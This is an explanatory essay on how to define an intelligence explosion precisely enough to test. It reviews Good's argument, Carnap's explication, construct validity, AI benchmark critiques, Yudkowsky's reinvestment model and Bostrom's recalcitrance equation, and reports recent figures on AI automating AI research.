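# Intelligence explosion: defining the concept so that it can be tested

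## Good's argument and the ideas needed to examine it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence that begins when machines become able to design machines better than themselves. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave the standard argument for it in 1965. People often call it "the singularity", but that word has other meanings too. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), distinguishes a loose meaning (technological change so fast that nobody can predict its results) from a strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). The paper's central meaning is Good's, in which machines build better machines, which then build still better ones.

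### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mostly about the brain, on the view that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of human thought. The argument for an explosion takes three sentences. As a list of steps it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
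2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 4 is missing from Good's three sentences. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls it implicit, although Good does write in the summary of his own paper that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones.

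Chalmers supplies the reasoning behind Good's argument. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are. It can then design a machine better than the best they could build, and so better than itself. This successor is a better designer than its maker, so it can design a machine better than any its maker could, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Chalmers adds that the machines must use these abilities, and that a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could stop the sequence.

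This argument is reasonable, but it follows only that each step produces a machine that is better by some unspecified amount, after some unspecified time. Good also defines the first ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people, so human intelligence is far behind before any explosion has happened. "Explosion" must therefore describe what happens after that machine exists, and Good leaves much of that open.

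Good gives no figure for the size of each improvement. Chalmers fills this gap by requiring every machine to be more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 10 per cent, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. This requirement depends on an extra assumption, the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument, but he says it needs to hold only for some class of machines and for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

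Good also doesn't say how long each step takes. If each design cycle lasted a century, machines would still get steadily further ahead of humans, but few people would call the result an explosion. Chalmers bases speed on a separate premise, that smarter-than-human machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Even so, he claims only that machines would go on to reach superintelligence "within decades", though he allows that "within years" would not be unreasonable.

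Improvement may also get harder as machines become more intelligent. A post from Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy compares machine design with chess, where additional computing power yields less and less additional skill. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, going from a level of 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the rate of progress, and intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. The post calls such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, concedes that nobody can know, and places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also objects to Good's "unquestionably", because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the process.

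The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad offers some historical support. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad argues that they plainly did not. This is decent evidence that hardware gains produce much smaller gains in intelligence. It is weaker evidence about design ability, since packing more transistors onto a chip is not the same as being a better designer. The comparison also requires a scale for measuring intelligence, which nobody has, so it is unclear what a computer 33 million times more intelligent would be like.

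Finally, Good leaves open the unit for measuring how much "better" one machine is than another. If successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their progress looks like an explosion, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like steady growth. Chalmers concedes that for any intelligence measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He requires only that the measure fit our ordinary sense of intelligence reasonably well.

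Chalmers also shows how to state the argument without the word "intelligence". It requires one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. This version makes it easier to see how much Good assumes. Skill at designing machines might explode while wisdom, or the ability to do science, lags behind.

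### Three outcomes from the same premises

A small example shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is at level 100 and takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent better. Later gains might stay at 10 per cent, or they might shrink to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, which is Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns. In either case, each design cycle might keep taking two years, or each might take half as long as the one before because every machine thinks twice as fast as the one that designed it.

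| Successor | Level if gains halve each time | Level if gains stay at 10% | Year of completion, two years per cycle | Year of completion, each cycle half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 115.5 | 121 | 4 | 3 |
| 3rd | 118.4 | 133.1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 119.9 | 146.4 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 10th | 121.3 | 259.4 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 50th | 121.4 | 11,739 | 100 | just under 4 |

With shrinking gains, the series levels off a little above 121. Each machine improves on its maker, for ever, but the fiftieth successor is only about a tenth better than the first. With steady gains and steady cycles, growth is exponential, which produces a large increase over a century but is slower than the growth of many ordinary investments. With steady gains and halving cycles, the tenth successor arrives about a day and a half before the end of year four, and infinitely many more would have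 to arrive in the time left, so the level passes every finite number before the year ends.

Good's premises are true in all three cases. The size of the gains and the length of the cycles also matter independently of each other. If the gains shrink while each cycle takes half as long as the last, infinitely many machines are built within four years, but none of them exceeds 121.4.

Chalmers notes that physics would prevent the infinite case from happening literally, but argues that the process could still carry machines far beyond people before it stopped. Shorter cycles alone also don't guarantee a final date. If the cycles took 2 years, then 1, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year (two years divided by the number of the cycle), the total time would grow without limit.

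### Words for growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, as in 100, 110, 120, 130. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, as in 100, 110, 121, 133.1. Technically, "exponential" describes the shape of the curve, so a savings account earning 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, even though the word just means fast in everyday speech.

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, which is the time it takes to double. If one cycle of improvement takes time T and multiplies the level by a factor g, the doubling time is T / log₂(g). If each cycle takes two years and raises the level by 10 per cent, the doubling time is 2 / log₂(1.1), or about 14.5 years. The length of the cycle is the generation time, and Ord warns against confusing it with the doubling time. A cycle that takes one second and doubles the level has the same doubling time as one that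 takes two seconds and quadruples it.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, tracked the "time horizon" of AI models on mostly software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord describes its growth in recent years as exponential, or perhaps faster. It is faster than exponential only if the doubling time is shrinking. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold a year, which is extremely quick, but the growth would still be exponential as long as the doubling time stayed at four months.

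In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, which takes it from 100 to 110, 132 and then 171.6. At those rates, the doubling time falls from 7.3 months to 3.8 and then 2.6. Ord calls growth super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. Some super-exponential growth, such as that of the halving cycles, reaches infinity at a finite date, and Ord calls this singular growth. The 10, 20, 30 pattern is also super-exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

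In Good's argument, a feedback loop drives the intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. A familiar example is the howl of a microphone placed near its own speaker. Ord points out that the howl gets louder in steps. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises about once every tenth of a second.

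*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better AI systems. Such a loop alone does not guarantee an explosion. The 10, 5, 2.5 series is also a feedback loop, but it fades out because each step returns half of what goes in. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies arguably contain feedback loops, and AI has had them for a long time.

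### What AI research runs on

Good wrote about machines designing machines. In practice, AI companies improve their systems by using more computing power ("compute") and by finding better methods. These are separate factors in most modern versions of the argument.

Training compute is the computation used to produce a model. Experimental compute is the computation researchers use to try out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. Automated researchers also need compute to run on. This matters for Good's argument because a thousand extra AI researchers with no extra chips may have to wait to test their ideas.

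Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months.

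Other estimates in their survey are higher, at threefold a year for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and either 3.5-fold or tenfold a year for the whole process. The last two are supposed to measure the same thing, but over two years they compound to gains of about 12-fold and 100-fold, so anyone who bases a forecast on algorithmic efficiency should state which figure they used.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. When people talk about a software-driven explosion, they have in mind a fixed supply of chips, so that all further growth has to come from efficiency. Ord fairly objects to the label, because a model in which only efficiency grows describes an "efficiency explosion", with more and cheaper AI labour of the same quality,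 and does not model the growth of intelligence itself.

The last term, elasticity, is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If doubling the input doubles the output, the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input multiplies the output by about 1.41, and at 1.5 by about 2.83. Holding the other inputs fixed matters because AI companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, so rapid progress alone does not show how much either contributed.

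Whether improvement gets harder can be measured by the elasticity of a technology's rate of improvement with respect to its present level. If the elasticity is 1, a technology twice as good improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. The percentage growth rate rises with the level if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the Princeton chess comparison, the elasticity is one divided by the natural logarithm of the level, so it is about 0.14 at a level of 1,000 and half that at 1,000,000. Because elasticity can change in this way, a feedback loop that is strong today may be weak later.

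### From thought experiment to company policy

Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had mostly ignored the argument, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. The subject has since become practical, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing more and more of its development work to its own systems, but states that no system can yet design its successor alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

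OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of AI work for every human workday. The company also judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

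Lines of code and hours of agent time measure activity, and OpenAI concedes that their relation to research progress is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates progress directly. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A single doubling of the rate could be the start of runaway progress, a move to a steeper exponential, or a spurt before a plateau.

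Company safety policies now contain thresholds for this kind of speed-up, so the choice of definition matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

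## What makes a concept exact enough to test

Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement is, how long it takes and what unit measures it. Making the concept exact means filling those gaps, which is easy to do badly. A definition can be so loose that no result would count against it, or so narrow that it no longer describes what people were arguing about. Philosophers and psychologists have worked on both problems for decades, mostly without considering AI.

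### Carnap's four requirements

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950) calls this kind of replacement "explication" in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He wants people to clarify the old concept informally before replacing it, using examples of what it does and doesn't cover. For instance, someone explicating "salt" should say whether they mean table salt or the much wider class of compounds that chemists call salts. Carnap complains that philosophers often skip this step when they try to answer questions such as "What is causality?" or "What is life?"

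Because the starting point is vague, no explication is simply correct. It can only be more or less satisfactory, and Carnap has four requirements for it:

1. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, though he permits considerable differences.
2. It must be exact, with explicit rules for its use that connect it to other scientific concepts.
3. It must be fruitful, which means useful for stating general laws.
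4. It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

The requirements for a good explication can conflict. "Fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, so people who called whales fish were using the word correctly. Zoologists could have defined that class exactly, but they chose a narrower one, cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, because those animals have much more in common and more general statements are true of them. The new concept is less similar to the old one but more fruitful. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that it may be just as vague as the old one. He concludes, contrary to Carnap's wording, that a good explication need not reduce vagueness as long as it doesn't add any.

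### From "warm" to temperature

Carnap illustrates the requirements with heat. The word "warm" sorts things into groups, "warmer than" puts them in order, and temperature gives each of them a number. For temperature to be similar to the everyday idea of warmth, things that feel warmer must usually have higher temperatures.

An exact concept need not always agree with the older concept it replaces. Suppose someone enters a mildly heated room twice, once from an overheated room and once from the cold. The room may feel warmer the second time even though the thermometer gives the same reading, or a slightly lower one. People then say they were wrong about the room, and they keep using the thermometer. Physicists could have defined temperature so that things that feel equally warm always have the same temperature. This would have been closer to the old concept, but it would have made both the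 measurements and the laws more complicated.

A quantity also needs laws that connect it to other things. Carnap mentions quantities in psychology that had exact testing procedures but that researchers eventually dropped because they found no such laws. In such a case, a ranking may be the best available. If physicists could see mercury expand but couldn't measure by how much, they could still define "warmer".

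In Good's argument, the claim that each machine designs a better one requires only a ranking of machines by intelligence. To test whether intelligence is growing exponentially or faster, we also need to compare the size of each gain with the next, which a ranking doesn't let us do. With only a ranking, we can report that better machines are arriving more often, but not how fast intelligence is growing.

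A single loose word may also need several exact replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how Carnap split "confirm" into two senses, making a hypothesis probable and making it more probable than before. A finding that raises a hypothesis from 1 per cent to 10 per cent confirms it in the second sense but leaves it improbable. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several reasonable-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap traced this result to mixing the two senses, which he admitted he had done himself in parts of his book's first edition. "Explosion" is open to a similar confusion, because it can refer to how high machine intelligence gets or to how fast it is rising.

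### Changing the subject

Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected in 1963 that explication doesn't solve the typical philosophical problem. He argued that exact rules for a scientific concept merely "change the subject". For example, someone who wonders what the feeling of warmth is will not learn it from a thermometer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many traditional problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears once stated exactly was only a confusion. He also denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages. The first reply is a little too convenient, since someone with a bad definition could use it to dismiss any question the definition fails to answer.

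Brun's more useful response is that whoever proposes a definition should specify which uses of the old concept it has to preserve for the purpose at hand. For example, botanists define "berry" in a way that excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. This is fine in biology, but a cook would be right to say that the botanist had changed the subject. Brun grants that Strawson has a valid point when the ordinary concept is itself under investigation.

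In Good's idea, machines design better machines, and each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose a company defined an intelligence explosion as a tenfold rise in the computing power of its largest model. The definition would be exact and easy to check, but the company could satisfy it by buying more chips, even if its machines designed nothing.

### Tying a concept to observations

Even a good definition needs evidence that a given measurement captures what it defines. Psychologists face this problem constantly, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to address it. A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate to explain how people perform on a test. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that attribute.

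"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) holds that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. It calls the whole system of laws a "nomological network". These laws can connect constructs to each other, constructs to observations, or observations to each other. A construct is scientifically admissible only if the laws connect it to some observation, directly or through other constructs.

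Their main example is a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This supports the anxiety interpretation, but the test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition explanation unlikely.

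People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. They then found that different observers got the same readings, that the readings fitted simple laws, and that a theory of moving molecules could explain them. By then touch was plainly the worse guide. Researchers could likewise start by trusting a measure of AI progress because it agrees with their impressions and later use it to correct them, but only after it had built a comparable record of success.

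Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study didn't test the theory properly. Researchers may then revise the theory, but they must collect new data to test the revision. This rule would stop a forecaster from rescuing a failed prediction of an intelligence explosion by redefining the term afterwards.

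People also have to agree on what a concept means before they can agree on the evidence for it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same results may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Two people who define an intelligence explosion differently could likewise disagree about whether a graph shows one.

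Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Agreement in the right places

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned part of this into a practical check. A new measure needs both convergent evidence, meaning that very different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different things do not agree strongly.

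In a 1930s study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently depended much more on the method than on the trait.

Another case is a test of "social intelligence" that failed because it correlated too strongly with a different kind of test. Three of its parts correlated with each other at between 0.23 and 0.31, but the part on sense of humour correlated at 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test. The scores gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

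New AI models tend to do better than old ones at almost everything, so a strong correlation between two AI tests is weak evidence that they measure the same ability. For an intelligence explosion, the discriminant check, which tests whether a measure is distinct from things it isn't meant to measure, is probably more important. For example, someone who claims to measure how much AI contributes to its own progress should show that the measure doesn't simply rise with the company's spending on chips.

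The educational psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. For example, OpenAI's count of agent-workdays can be a valid measure of activity without being a valid measure of research progress.

Messick combined the older types of validity into a single judgement with six aspects. These aspects concern whether the tasks cover the subject, whether a theory explains how people perform them, whether the scoring matches the structure of the ability, whether the results generalise, whether the scores relate to other measures as expected, and what happens when people act on the scores. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or too broad and let something irrelevant affect the score. For instance, a history exam written in needlessly difficult prose gives poor readers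 lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves.

### How AI benchmarks measure up

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied these standards to tests of language models. They used a keyword search, an AI model and human reviewers to narrow 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences up to 2024 down to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts then recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure and how.

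Almost all of the 445 papers had a weakness somewhere. While 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten papers used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Two benchmarks show how a score can misrepresent a model's ability. AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with coaching, arguing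 that if it raises pupils' test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

The review is decent evidence about academic benchmarks but weaker evidence about the measures behind claims of an intelligence explosion, because it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. Most papers also had only one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed.

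*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the problem statistically. Its basic model assumes that tests of the same ability share a signal and that each test also has its own errors. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should then agree more closely with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities.

### Well-posed problems

Mathematicians have another useful standard. In the early twentieth century, Jacques Hadamard called a problem well posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution depends continuously on the data, so that a slight change in the data can't make the answer jump. Calculating how heat will spread through a metal bar is well posed, but calculating yesterday's temperatures from today's is not, because a tiny error in today's readings can produce an enormous error in the answer.

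Hadamard's conditions apply to mathematical problems, so applying them to a definition is only an analogy. Still, the question "When will the intelligence explosion happen?" has no answer if the gains from each machine to the next shrink quickly enough. If the explosion starts "where the curve turns sharply upwards", there are many possible dates, because an exponential curve has no special turning point, and where it seems to bend depends on how someone draws the axes.

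Small errors in the data can also matter a great deal. Suppose a capability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 20 years. If each takes 10 per cent less time, they fit into 10 years. But the second doubling takes 11.4 months in the first case and 10.8 in the second, a difference of about 18 days. If the doubling time doesn't shrink, the doublings never end. Growth might be very fast in any of these cases, but anyone who defines the explosion by the date when the doublings end would have to measure doubling times to within days to predict the right decade.

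### Six questions for any definition

These standards lead to six questions to ask about any definition of an intelligence explosion:

1. What quantity does it refer to?
2. On what scale does that quantity rise?
3. Which inputs, such as chips and human researchers, have to stay fixed?
4. What threshold separates an explosion from ordinary progress?
5. Over what period must the change happen?
6. What observation would count against it?

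The claim "AI progress is exploding" answers none of the six questions. A made-up prediction that answers all six is that if a company's chips and human staff stay at their present level, the doubling time of its algorithmic efficiency will fall from nine months to less than five within two years. A doubling time of still nine months after two years would refute it. The prediction would be hard to test in practice because companies keep adding chips and staff, so somebody would have to estimate how much of the progress came from those additions.

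A definition can answer the questions without being a good one. Suppose the doubling time fell to four months and then stayed there. The prediction would have come true, so by this definition an intelligence explosion would have occurred, even though growth would only have moved to a steeper exponential. The definition would be exact and testable, but it would fail Carnap's first requirement, similarity to the original idea.

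## Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The loop in Good's argument, in which machines use their intelligence to make more intelligence, resembles investing money and then reinvesting the profits. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on this comparison. An AI, or a population of AIs, uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more thinking, which it can reinvest in the same way, and the question is how large the return is.

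Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from an economic boom. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds, and concluded that it might double every few months. But Hanson's model leaves out the smarter-than-human minds that Good cared about.

### A chain reaction of thinking

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a nuclear reactor, though he denies that he is arguing by analogy. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes and rose about 16,000-fold before the shutdown.

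Yudkowsky sketches three cases for machine intelligence. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because better designs are exponentially harder to find, so work w returns only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the return to 6.915, and another round raises it by less than 0.00001.

In "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, so AI raises the growth rate gradually. The world economy arguably also has a k slightly above 1, where people have long reinvested their discoveries and growth has been roughly exponential.

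In an intelligence explosion, k is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest quickly by rewriting its own software or buying time on other people's servers. Yudkowsky expects this because humans have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. They put the gains from farming and science into better tools, but their neurons did not get faster.

The reactor is a less helpful model than it looks. With any fixed k above 1, growth is exponential, even in a bomb, so combustion and explosion differ only in speed. That speed depends on delays as well as on k. Fermi's reactor was slow because a few of its neutrons were emitted late, and with the same k and no delay, its neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nobody has a unit for counting thinking the way Fermi could count neutrons.

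Yudkowsky deliberately avoids fixing a definition of intelligence. He usually means the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many domains, but he admits that this doesn't correspond very directly to most of the historical record. He prefers to pose the question in terms of "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains". He compares this to asking why fire is hot. Someone who began by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance from an old, mistaken theory of burning, would build a bad answer into the question.

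He also gives a good example of an exact definition that measures the wrong thing. One researcher defined self-improvement as a rise in an isolated program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. That length can grow only as the logarithm of time, which seems to rule out an explosion. But a machine could invent powerful technologies without improving in this sense.

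### What brains, chess programs and chips can show

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from cases where more effort or more hardware led to more capability. None of them involves a machine improving itself.

Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky thinks that in many important ways they get more than four times the results. Evolution also didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence against the view that each step up in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, but it comes from a single lineage, and there is no unit for measuring "results". Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that *Homo erectus* may have its own name because it lived so long ago, in which case the two periods may not cover equal steps in intelligence. The prefrontal cortex also grew more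 than the rest of the cortex, about sixfold, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from a bigger brain and how much from a better-organised one.

In chess, exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Sceptics about an intelligence explosion usually cite this pattern. Better algorithms have produced much larger gains. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power, and a lead of 500 points means an expected score of about 95 per cent. So software can improve greatly without better hardware. But people wrote the better software, and being good at chess doesn't help a program to write chess programs.

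Chips come closer to a real loop, because engineers use computers to design them. Intel's investment in research and factories rose exponentially, but the computing power of its processors rose faster. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on computers. If chip speed doubles every 18 months of the researchers' own time, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second takes 9, the third takes 4.5, and infinitely many fit into three years. He doesn't believe the three-year figure, but he does believe that faster researchers would improve chips faster than the historical trend.

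Yudkowsky argues that an explosion is unlikely to be prevented by chips getting harder to improve just as the researchers speed up. If the difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent one, it should already have held human engineers to less than exponential progress, which it didn't. It would be an odd coincidence if it started rising more steeply exactly when AIs took over the work. I see no easy rebuttal to this for the part of the work that consists of thinking.

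It is a weaker answer for the rest of the work, since having designers who think a thousand times faster doesn't get a chip factory built a thousand times faster.

The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases, and that people should model the causes of growth in each one instead of choosing a preferred curve.

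### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea into an equation in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, and O is "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

Suppose all the effort comes from the system itself and is proportional to its intelligence, so O = cI. Let I₀ and R₀ be the starting values of intelligence and recalcitrance, and let a = c/R₀. There are three simple cases:

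1. Recalcitrance stays at R₀. Then dI/dt = aI, so I = I₀e^(at), which is exponential growth.
2. Recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so R = R₀I/I₀. The extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel, leaving dI/dt = aI₀. Then I = I₀(1 + at), which is linear growth.
3. Recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so R = R₀I₀/I. Then dI/dt = aI²/I₀, so I = I₀/(1 − at), which reaches infinity at t = 1/a.

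With a starting level of 100 and a = 0.1 per year, the results are:

| Year | Recalcitrance rises with I | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110.5 | 111.1 |
| 5 | 150 | 164.9 | 200 |
| 9 | 190 | 246.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 271.8 | infinite |

After a year the three levels are within about 1 per cent of each other, so early data would be little help in telling them apart.

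Bostrom's example of an explosion uses falling recalcitrance. As Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports, intelligence in that example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. (The formula in case 3 would put the first doubling at nine months. The figure of 7.5 comes out if outsiders also contribute a constant effort, equal to the system's own at the start.)

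Bostrom justifies the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that intelligence rose in step with transistor counts.

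The first objection is weaker than Thorstad suggests, because whether recalcitrance rose or fell over those 43 years depends on the unit of I. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about 3 million-fold. If I is the number of transistors, the effort per extra transistor fell about 165,000-fold, and Bostrom's equation still leads to infinity. If I is the number of doublings, the effort per doubling rose 18-fold, and growth slows. Thorstad's case depends on the second objection, which is probably right.

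Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, an AI could be run on more hardware or given a whole library to read. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence Explosion Kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, points out that spare hardware and unread content provide one-off gains, and that fast growth after that has to come from a huge increase in effort.

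### A mind that can improve only itself

Benthall (2015) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance might also rise. If a system finds the easy improvements first, each later one takes longer to find. When effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a steady amount per year, much as in case 2. Benthall's claim that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility seems unfair, because Thorstad reports that Bostrom expects diminishing returns from improvements to brain emulations (computer simulations of particular brains).

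Benthall then examines prediction, an ability that any intelligent system needs. The model is a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a "prior" (how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any data) and updates it on the evidence. Such a system can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior by thinking, because anything it learns counts as data, and to get better data it has to interact with the outside world.

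This is a decent argument against the idea that a program with no way to get more chips or data could think its way to superintelligence. But it doesn't establish how far away the limits are, and a system that wastes most of its computing power could improve a great deal before reaching them. It also doesn't cover systems that can get more chips and data. Benthall accepts that how hard these are to get depends on the environment, and that the argument is not decisive.

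### From one machine to the next

Chalmers states the case for superintelligence without an equation, in three premises. Each carries the proviso that nothing such as a disaster or a ban intervenes:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, within centuries.
2. If there is, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, then within decades there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

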